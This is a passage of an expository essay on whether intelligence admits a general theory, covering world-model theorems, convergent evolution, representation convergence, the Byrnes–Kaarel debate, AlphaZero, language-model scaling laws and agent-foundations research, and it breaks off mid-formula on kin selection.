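Marr, who gave the example of the cash register, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

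1. The computational level covers what the system works out, and why that is the right thing to work out.
2. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it follows.
3. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

At the implementation level, a crow and a language model have little in common beyond basic physics. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

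There is at least one good example of very different systems sharing an algorithm. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared monkeys' dopamine neurons with temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists had invented to train programs. The method adjusts its predictions when outcomes are better or worse than predicted. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a monkey gets unexpected juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the burst moves to the light, and if the juice doesn't come, the firing dips. The program's error signal behaves the same way. But this is one signal in one part of the brain, and it doesn't explain what else the monkey knows.

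At the computational level, Marr explained one ability at a time, such as seeing depth. A general theory at this level needs a problem that all intelligent systems face. The leading candidate is steering a changing world towards some outcome. Several theorems are supposed to show that anything that does this well must contain a model of its world.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" on such a theorem. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as the control tower at an airport. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, as low as possible.

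Suppose that when the system is in a particular state, a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Overall, the first outcome occurs 60% of the time and the second 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose the first action more often, it could change the split to 70% and 30% and reduce the entropy to 0.88 bits, so it wasn't the best possible regulator. The best regulator may use several actions in one state only if they all lead to the same outcome, and it could then drop all but one without loss. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this assignment of actions to states a model of the system. They accept that more complicated regulators can do just as well without being models.

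This is a very weak sense of "model". John Wentworth complains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator could copy the state of the system and still count as a model of it. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's whole state, so it never has to infer that state from partial information. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a crow that gets caught by every hawk would meet it by having perfectly predictable outcomes.

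Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a delay. The regulator sees some information now, has to store something about it, and later sees more information that determines what kind of decision it faces. For example, a crow might look at the sky in the morning and learn only in the afternoon whether it needs to find food or shelter. If a 70% chance of rain and an 80% chance would ever call for different decisions, the crow's memory has to distinguish between them. If its memory also has to be as small as possible, the crow should forget everything else about the sky. Wentworth proves that the smallest memory that still allows the best decisions is equivalent to the probabilities of the possible states of the world, given what the regulator has seen. A real crow makes imperfect decisions and doesn't need the smallest possible memory, so the proof describes an ideal that animals only approximate.

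Artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that regulates successfully as if it had beliefs about its surroundings. This result applies very widely, but the model depends partly on the observer, which raises some of the same trouble as Searle's claim that a wall can be interpreted as running a word processor.

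### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) defines a world model as a predictive model that gives a good estimate of how likely each next situation is, for every current situation and action. The paper assumes a world with finitely many situations and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole situation, always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and is given its goals. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

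The theorem is that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the probabilities. The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot crow has to peck a latch ten times, and each peck has a 30% chance of opening it. We offer the robot two ways to succeed. If its first move is to the left, the latch must open at most r times. If its first move is to the right, the latch must open more than r times. The robot can't influence the latch, so it should choose whichever result is more likely:

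| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches from right to left at r = 3. A perfect agent would switch there only if the latch's probability were between about 0.26 and 0.35, so we have learned roughly how the latch behaves without touching it. With a hundred pecks, the range would narrow to about one percentage point. Repeating this for every situation and action gives the whole model.

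An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 201 subgoals gives an error of at most 0.05. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same accuracy if it can handle 2,001 subgoals. So an agent that usually fails must still carry accurate information about its world if it does this well at very long tasks. Rare events are an exception. If a latch jams once in a thousand pecks, the perfect agent with 201 subgoals may be wrong about that probability by 0.003, which is three times the probability itself.

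*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, also proves that agents which care only about the next step need no such model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work. But it can know that pecking opens a box more often than pulling does without knowing whether pecking works 2% of the time or 99%.

An experiment tested the method on a randomly generated world with 20 situations and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest sequence the agent could handle with an average shortfall of 4%. The method therefore tolerates some failures in a very small world,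 but the experiment doesn't show that it could recover the world model of an animal such as a crow.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. "Contain" is therefore a better word for the title than "need". A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. The theorem belongs at Marr's computational level because it shows what information any competent agent must have, but not which algorithm the agent uses.

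It also matters what counts as a world model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that researchers use the term loosely, for anything from a predictor of the next state to a system that generates observations and actions together. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot can keep looking at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them. The theorem doesn't refute his claim that robots can do without an explicit description, since the information may be spread throughout the rules that link what the robot sees to what it does.

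*World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises a more serious difficulty. The method works only if the agent is competent. Suppose the robot crow always moves left, whatever the value of r. We would conclude that the latch never opens, and the robot would be competent in a world where that was true. The paper proves that a false model like this can exist whenever the agent falls short in the real world. It adds that general agents are usually close to optimal only at certain critical steps, so we should expect to recover a reliable model only for those steps.

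Richens and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that we can measure competence. We can measure an agent's success rate, but the theorem compares that rate with the best possible one. Calculating the best possible rate for every goal would require already knowing how the world works.

The method also depends on being able to give the agent goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task they face, and argues that they must then hold that information in memory. A real crow's situation is closer to this, since we can't give it instructions about latches.

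*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions, so the result also covers agents that see only part of the situation and agents that choose partly at random. An agent that chooses at random must have a δ below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move would always have at least half the best possible chance of achieving an either-or goal of this kind, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also gives a version for simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, in which the error shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

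An agent with one goal needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers policies that are optimal for a single reward. If all worlds are equally likely beforehand, learning the optimal policy for a world with 20 situations and five actions provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information about that world. A full description of the world consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. We may therefore learn very little from a chess engine, which only has to win, about how a game would go if a player tried to lose.

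Even a complete world model in this sense can lack causal knowledge. If grubs and rotten bark always appear together, a crow can find grubs without knowing whether the bark attracts the grubs or the grubs rot the bark. The difference would matter if someone moved the bark. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned an approximate causal model. So the theorems tie different abilities to different kinds of knowledge, and a general theory could contain laws of this sort.

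### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Evolution provides some evidence about whether intelligent systems share common principles. Salamon and colleagues point out that complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses resembled a flatworm. If complex learning required an unlikely collection of special tricks, we would not expect it to have evolved so often. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson's caution that evolving a nervous system in the first place may have taken enormous luck. We would not notice how rare that luck was, because only creatures with nervous systems can ask the question.

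The theorem on world models suggests one reason for the convergence. Richens and colleagues speculate that an animal would have to learn a world model if a mistake could kill it, so that it had to choose correctly between long courses of action the first time. It could then use the model for many other purposes. They think this explanation might replace theories that social life or an uncertain food supply drove the evolution of intelligence. That claim goes too far on present evidence, because an animal can survive without making near-optimal choices, and natural selection can supply instincts for the choices that matter most.

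Species that evolve the same ability also needn't share a mechanism for it. Bats and insects both fly, and the same aerodynamics applies to both, but their wings differ in structure and origin. Salamon and colleagues suggest that many different specific abilities can be used to approximate general intelligence. People, for instance, use their visual systems to think about abstract ideas, but struggle to do long sums in their heads. If Salamon and colleagues are right, crows and octopuses may have developed flexible learning from quite different skills.

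Salamon and colleagues also treat brain size as evidence. If intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more of the same tissue, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding circuits. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. But the correlation is small in people. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found an average correlation of 0.24, so brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variance in test scores. Size is also a poor guide across distantly related species. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that parrot and crow brains have far more densely packed neurons than primate brains. More tissue seems to help, but this doesn't show whether the tissue does the same thing in a crow as in a monkey.

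### Do neural networks see the same world?

Researchers can compare the insides of artificial networks much more directly. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis". They claim that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data, because all the data comes from the same reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

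In one test, Huh and colleagues used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image network represented most similarly. They then did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, with scores of up to about 0.16. A score of 0.16 means that one or two of the ten matched on average, whereas chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether to call 0.16 strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

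Rishi Jha and colleagues found stronger evidence for text models in 2025. They learned to translate one model's representations of sentences into another's without using any sentence that both models had processed. This would hardly be possible unless the two sets of representations had a similar overall shape.

In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues objected that some measures of similarity rise merely because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The remaining similarity was in which items the networks place close together, such as a crow and a raven.

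So there is some convergence, though probably less than the hypothesis claims. Human interests may explain it more simply than the structure of reality does, because people chose what to photograph and what to write in the captions. All of this evidence comes from artificial neural networks trained by similar methods, so it supports a theory of such networks better than it supports a theory that also covers animals such as crows.

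### An archipelago of experts

Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection has built separate mental devices. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) argues that learning produces much the same result, because human experts have large collections of narrow skills and few general principles.

Kilov is responding to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that covers gravity, light and sound. They contrast this with a vast collection of calculators, each good at one thing. Kilov thinks most human thought would fail this standard.

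His first piece of evidence is that people seldom notice analogies. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, only three of 15 people found the solution without a hint. When the experimenters told people to use the story, between 76% and 100% succeeded.

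Experts' skills also transfer less than one might expect. Surgeons' experience of keyhole operations did not predict how well they did on a simulator meant to imitate them. Radiologists search images for small signs of disease, but they were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to new rules, and expert accountants had more trouble with a new tax law. Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess, but drew only 3–3 against him a month later, when both could use computers to calculate tactics.

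Kilov suggests that even great discoveries may come from producing many ideas and keeping the few that work. If so, some scientists will have several successes by luck. He says that if ten thousand people each tossed a coin twenty times, about ten would get fifteen or more heads. The correct figure is about 200, which strengthens his argument.

He concludes that a machine made of millions of specialised modules, with no common principles or shared representations, would deserve to be called generally intelligent. He calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts". This is a reasonable use of the term, since by his account we already call people intelligent for much the same thing.

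The evidence is weaker as a case against common principles. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces stand at random, but so would any learner, since random positions contain no patterns to use. The tumour experiment shows that people can use a shared structure once someone points it out. Kilov's examples concern skills that people have already learned. A radiologist's skill may be useless for finding Waldo, but the same person could have trained as a surgeon or an accountant. Skills may therefore be separate even if one process produced them all. Kilov accepts that experts sometimes achieve real transfer between fields, and counts the inverse square law as an example.

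### Principles without a ranking

Pei Wang, a computer scientist, looks for common principles in how systems learn. According to his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, such a theory should describe the intelligent systems that exist in nature and explain how to build artificial ones. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", where "insufficient" means that the system is finite, open to new information and working in real time.

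Wang contrasts intelligence with instinct. A system that always gives the same response to the same problem runs on instinct, however good the response is. An intelligent system changes its responses based on experience. By this definition, a chess engine that never learns has no intelligence. AIXI, which ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, also fails because it has unlimited computing power. A language model is harder to classify because it can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but its network usually stays fixed after training.

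Wang intends his theory to apply to people, animals, computers, groups and even aliens. Pavlov's conditioned dogs used past experience to predict what came next, and Wang expects every intelligent system to do the same, though the details differ between species. He tries to leave out whatever is peculiar to humans, and describes NARS, a reasoning program meant to put the theory's principles into practice.

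*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, argues that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. That seems right. A crow that keeps revising its methods but never finds a grub has adapted in some sense, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Wang's principles are also mostly qualitative. They explain why any system with limited time and memory should learn from experience, but they don't predict how many attempts a crow will need to open a box.

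Wang proposes that, if everything else is equal, the system that adapts faster, accepts more kinds of information or uses its resources more efficiently is more intelligent. A system's degree of intelligence is m/n if it is more intelligent than m of the n systems comparable to it, so a crow that beats three out of four other crows scores 0.75. But the rule cannot rank a crow that learns faster against one that learns with less effort, because everything else is not equal. Wang concedes that his theory cannot compare every pair of systems, but he considers it good enough for now and hopes that progress in the field will lead to a more general measure.

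## Can a simple learning method explain what it goes on to learn?

Even if Wang is right that every intelligent system learns from experience by the same principles, a crow and a language model would still end up knowing quite different things, and those principles might explain very little of what either one knows. Steven Byrnes and Kaarel, who publishes under his first name, argued about this in March 2025. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

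### Thinking as an endless task

Kaarel compares understanding thinking with understanding mathematics. However much mathematics people discover, he expects that more of importance will remain undiscovered, so no grand theorem will ever complete the subject. He thinks the same is true of working out how to think, because mathematical ideas are also tools for thinking. Someone who has mastered linear algebra doesn't just know more facts about vectors. She thinks in vectors about problems that she used to translate into simpler terms. If useful mathematical ideas never run out, neither do useful ways of thinking. (Kaarel admits that he hasn't properly justified the claim that mathematics is endless in this sense.)

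In *general intelligence is not that definite* (2025), Kaarel argues that a human mind could be hard to understand even though it is finite, because it is much easier to specify a thing than to understand it. A cube takes one line to specify, but few people can see at once that its 24 rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals. Similarly, engineers can have every number in a neural network without understanding the network. The gap is wider for something that keeps changing how it works, as people do when they invent words, notations and scientific methods.

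He then considers a machine for doing mathematics whose structure is fixed and well understood, so that learning only fills in the contents. He thinks that, to a very good approximation, it has two possible outcomes. The machine may get nowhere, even with as much computing power as would fit in the galaxy. Or it may get somewhere by building new ways to think out of what it learns, in which case its makers understand only the base. They would be like someone who knows the laws of physics and the initial state of a universe but doesn't understand the life that arises in it. Kaarel says only "maybe" to the claim that a machine that stayed fully understandable could never prove Fermat's Last Theorem with a galaxy's worth of computing.

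He also objects to describing a real mind as a computable approximation of AIXI, which he compares to calling some theorem "an approximate grand formula for math". An approximate universal predictor that has to forecast the weather might work by having people evolve, develop language and physics, invent computers, and eventually write good weather simulations. Calling all this an approximation of ideal prediction leaves out nearly everything that makes the forecasts good. He seems right about mechanism, but an ideal can be informative without describing any real system. Nobody can build the physicist Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, but it sets a limit on the efficiency of every real engine, and AIXI's score limits every other agent's score in the same way.

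Kaarel's short answer to how thinking works is that "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use". He concedes in a footnote that this view doesn't easily explain why being good at things seems to have a unity. If thinking is a vast assortment of different components, it is odd that ability in one field so often comes with ability in another. He calls the tension interesting but doesn't resolve it.

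Thomson's explanation of the general factor would remove some of the tension. Components such as language, or the habit of checking an inference, are useful in almost every field, so people with good ones will do better at many things. But his account doesn't explain how one brain can take up so many new fields, and Byrnes has a more natural explanation of that.

### Byrnes's finite algorithm

Byrnes accepts that there are endless things to learn, strategies for thinking about them, and strategies for choosing strategies. But he says that a finite, understandable learning algorithm can find all of these, and that the human genome builds one into the brain. If any mathematics is beyond people, he thinks the reason is something mundane, like a shortage of neurons.

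He expects many versions of the algorithm to work. Suppose a learner has often seen A, then B, then C. How strongly should it expect C the next time it sees A and B? One simple rule is:

expected chance of C = (times C followed + s) / (times A and B appeared + 2s)

The number s is a setting that makes the learner more or less cautious. Here are two choices of it:

| Experience so far | s = 1 | s = 10 |
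|---|---|---|
| C followed 2 times out of 2 | 75% | 55% |
| C followed 72 times out of 74 | 96% | 87% |
| C followed 1,000 times out of 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

The cautious setting works better where coincidences are common and the bold one where patterns are reliable, so neither is correct in general. Real learners have many such settings, including how long to keep memories and how similar two situations must be before the learner uses one as a guide to the other. Byrnes argues that the algorithm can learn with a wide range of settings, and that explaining why it succeeds doesn't require a theory of the best ones. He compares this with the idea that a reasoner's starting beliefs stop mattering after enough evidence.

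Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex doesn't refute Byrnes, who needs only a learner that does well in our world. Another participant in the discussion made a better objection, that evidence can only support a hypothesis the learner can form. A chimpanzee could see all the evidence for general relativity and never think of the theory. The learner in the table has the same problem. If C follows A and B only when it is raining, and the learner can't represent rain, more examples won't reveal the rule. So besides the right settings, Byrnes needs an algorithm that can form the hypotheses that matter. We can't check whether the brain's algorithm can do this, because nobody has written it down.

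Michael Nielsen points out in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* (2015) that the complexity and diversity of living things turned out to originate in a simple principle, natural selection. The complexity of brains and behaviour is therefore weak evidence against a simple explanation of intelligence.

Natural selection also shows that a simple principle can explain some features of an open-ended process, though perhaps not all of them. No biologist could have derived the crow from natural selection, but the statistician Ronald Fisher used it to explain why most species produce about as many males as females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who tend to have sons have more grandchildren, and that tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. This argument applies to both crows and octopuses, and it doesn't depend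 on knowing how either is built.

### Where the two still disagree

In his reply, Kaarel concedes that copying a newborn's mind closely enough to make an artificial one is a finite task, and that people could build a finite system and reasonably predict that it will have enormous effects. But he denies that knowing a newborn's learning algorithm would bring anyone close to understanding human learning.

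One of Kaarel's reasons is that intelligence depends on how fast a system finds things, not just on whether it would find them eventually. A very simple program can prove every provable theorem by going through all possible strings of symbols and checking whether each is a proof. With 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000, so the program would never reach an interesting proof in practice, and nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks that much of people's speed comes from methods they have learned.

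Kaarel also points out that people acquire new ways of learning. A newborn has no language, but an older child learns a great deal through it. He therefore doesn't see why the inborn part should be called the human learning algorithm, when so much learning depends on methods acquired later. One could answer that the inborn part lets people reprogram themselves with better methods, but he replies that it would then explain even less about how they think afterwards. He grants that most people mainly copy ways of thinking from others, and that copying is a more limited task than invention.

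History partly supports both positions. People 50,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours, but they had no algebra. One of their babies, raised in a modern city, would presumably learn it at school. That suggests, as Byrnes says, an inborn method powerful enough to learn things it was never adapted to. But someone who knew the method 50,000 years ago couldn't have predicted from it that people would develop algebra, or what algebra would be like.

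Part of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Byrnes wants to know whether and why a given kind of learner will become highly capable, while Kaarel wants to know what it will turn into. They also disagree about how much of people's ability to learn is inborn rather than acquired, and neither offers a way to measure it.

### One method, three board games

Byrnes's own example is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates, for a given position, which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. The program plays against itself, and after each batch of games it adjusts the network to bring its move estimates closer to the search's choices and its forecasts closer to the results of the games. Better estimates make the search stronger,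 which in turn provides better examples for the network.

AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of the game but no strategy. They trained separate networks for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with almost the same settings. The amount of random exploration depended on how many legal moves a typical position has. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six.

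Byrnes remarks that nobody found AlphaZero's best settings. If those settings had halved the practice games from 40 million to 20 million, they would have saved about 12 hours of training. That is a fair point about performance, and the method does explain why the program keeps improving.

Researchers had to study AlphaZero's trained network to find out what it had learned about chess. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that it had come to represent many human concepts, such as king safety, although nobody had taught it any. They found these by testing for concepts that people already had. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues described a way to extract concepts that go beyond human chess knowledge. They showed four grandmasters examples of AlphaZero's play that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters then did better on similar positions.

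Programs similar to AlphaZero also have weaknesses that nobody derived from the training method. KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way, plays far better than any person. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues reported training an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, mostly by tricking it into letting a large ring of its stones be captured. The opponent was otherwise a poor player. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help. Tom Tseng and colleagues later tried three kinds of defence, including retraining KataGo against such attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

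AlphaZero counts against any claim that a system must rework its thinking at every level to become very good at something hard. Training changes only the numbers in its network and leaves its search procedure fixed. Kaarel can reply that he was talking about mathematics and science, where a learner needs far more new ideas than in chess, and that AlphaZero's makers understand only its base. But if every successful system counts as one that nobody really understands, his claim is hard to test. A more useful question is which facts about a trained system people could have predicted from the way it learned. For AlphaZero and KataGo, they could have predicted steady improvement, but apparently not the trouble with rings of stones.

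### A formula for a language model's errors

For language models there is a quantitative prediction of this kind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error, or loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment, such as a word or part of a word. The loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, so the loss is close to zero when the model makes a confident correct guess. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, called parameters, and D is the number of fragments in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants, which researchers find by training many models and fitting the curve to the results.

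Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had popularized such formulas, called scaling laws, in 2020. They concluded that with ten times as much computing power, the network should be about five times larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that the network should be only about three times larger, with the rest of the computing power going into more text. They estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Doubling the size of the network therefore reduces the second term by about 21%.

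They tested their conclusion by comparing two models that needed roughly the same amount of computing to train. The predictions here come from putting their constants into the formula:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Fragments (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

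A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely fragments. Chinchilla did prove better than Gopher, despite having a quarter of the parameters. It also scored about 67.5% on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, against Gopher's 60%. The formula contains nothing about academic subjects and doesn't predict either score.

The constants are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed much of Hoffmann's data from a published graph, refitted the same formula, and got 0.35 for a, 0.37 for b and 1.82 for E.

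### Where the exponents come from

A fitted curve is a poor theory if nobody knows why its exponents have the values they do. Researchers have proposed explanations for both a and b.

Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues derived b from the statistics of language in 2026. Words that are close together are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. Suppose that the correlation between fragments n places apart falls as 1/n^c. A model can't use a correlation that is smaller than the random noise in its training data, and that noise falls as 1/√D. The greatest distance at which the model can use correlations therefore grows as D^(1/2c). Now suppose that the avoidable uncertainty about the next fragment falls as 1/n^h when a reader can use the previous n fragments. Putting the two together gives:

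b = h / 2c

For example, if c were 1 and h were 0.4, b would be 0.2, and ten times as much text would reduce this part of the loss by about 37%. Researchers can measure both c and h on the text without training a language model. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the results of training transformers of two designs on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. If the formula holds more widely, b is mainly a property of language.

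In 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore proposed an explanation for how a network's size affects its loss. A network represents each feature of a text as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the network's width. It represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and the features interfere with one another. For random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so the loss from this interference should halve when the width doubles. The researchers found roughly this relation in several families of published language models. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, the number of parameters grows as m³, so the exponent for N should be about 1/3, close to Hoffmann's estimate of 0.34 for a.

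The evidence on whether such laws carry over to other designs is mixed. In 2025 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied how a model's loss on one body of text is related to its loss on another. The relation depended mostly on the training data and hardly changed when they replaced transformers with Mamba, a quite different kind of network. But designs can still improve at different rates as they grow. In the same year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, and found that the loss fell with different exponents as computing power increased. Many smaller innovations made little difference to the exponents.

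So the formula has some generality, but it is still a system-dependent law, because its constants depend on the particular combination of network and text. Nobody has a similar formula for a crow, and it isn't obvious what D would be for one, since a crow chooses much of what it sees and hatches with instincts.

### The same error with different abilities

Even a perfectly accurate scaling law could predict a model's average error without predicting which abilities the model has. A 2023 toy model by Eric Michaud and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a language model learns separate skills one at a time, starting with the most often needed. If the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, then a model with ten skills still has about 6% of its avoidable loss, and one with 100 skills has about 0.6%. The loss falls along a smooth curve,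 although the model learns each skill all at once. The curve would be the same if geometry and cookery swapped places in the list, so it can't be used to tell which of them the model learns first.

A smooth fall in errors can also produce a sudden rise in success. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes 60%. Someone who knows how the steps fit together can predict this jump, but they have to learn that from the task because the scaling law doesn't include it. In practice, predictions of particular abilities often fail. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results in 2025 and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases.

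The error also doesn't show how an ability works. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions, where counting past the end starts again at zero. Some networks represented each number as an angle and added the angles, like moving the hand of a clock. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the dial and worked out the answer from the line through that midpoint and the centre. Both kinds of network could learn to add correctly. The method a network developed depended on details such as its width and how it combined its inputs. Byrnes thinks a theory can ignore settings like these, and he may well be right when it comes to predicting whether a network will learn to add. To find out which method a network was using, Zhong and colleagues had to examine it after training.

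## What depends on the answer for AI alignment?

Alignment researchers argue about general theories of intelligence because they want guarantees about systems that nobody has built yet and that may have little in common with today's transformer networks. People can examine how a small network adds numbers after training it, and a strange method does no harm. They want more assurance, and want it earlier, for a system that could run a company or break into other people's computers.

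### Theory before experiment

Researchers in agent foundations are trying to develop such a theory. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains that he can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet. He compares his field to the theory of computation, since Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. Altair thinks Turing was trying to help people build better computers. Readers of the essay objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic, and they seem to be right, but his theory still became useful to engineers.

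One reader objected that very little elegant mathematics turns out to describe the world, and that people remember only the successes. Computation may be a lucky exception. The reader also pointed out that researchers can already test their ideas on people and language models. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, it probably won't apply to the first dangerous AI, which is likely to be just as messy.

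Altair answered that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have such a theory, and he said it might take a few more years. Another researcher, Cole Wyeth, described a small success. He had used Solomonoff's theory to predict that language models would be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs without special training, and an experiment apparently confirmed this. So theories of ideal prediction can suggest experiments on existing systems, though this experiment had nothing to do with safety.

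### Momentum and fitness

Much of this argument goes back to 2018, when Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, contrasted two scientific concepts. Momentum has an exact definition, mass times velocity, which applies to an object whatever it is made of. Evolutionary fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect. Biologists can't write a simple equation for a crow's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the whole crow and its surroundings. For example, a longer beak helps if grubs are deep in the bark, but otherwise it is extra bone with no benefit.

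Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness "realism about rationality". People who hold this view tend to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, an ideal way of making decisions, and a correct degree of belief for any given evidence. (He didn't count AIXI as such a theory, for the same reason that he didn't count physics as a simple theory of biology.) He was sceptical of realism because human brains and neural networks are messy. He conceded that people cope well with things their ancestors never met, which favours realism. But an animal can also be fit in a new environment, as rabbits were in Australia, and this doesn't make fitness easier to put into an equation.

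The disagreement affects what people can predict about future AI. A friend of Ngo's argued that if we made a person vastly more intelligent, any contradictions in their values would break their thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind could still be a patchwork, and that there may be no single correct way to make a person that much smarter. If the friend was right, we could expect a powerful AI to have consistent goals even if we knew nothing about its design.

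Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that rationality was probably more like fitness than like momentum, but that this hardly mattered. Biologists can't calculate an organism's fitness from scratch, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. Demski wanted an equivalent theory for agents.

His example was kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping tends to spread if:

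r × b > c

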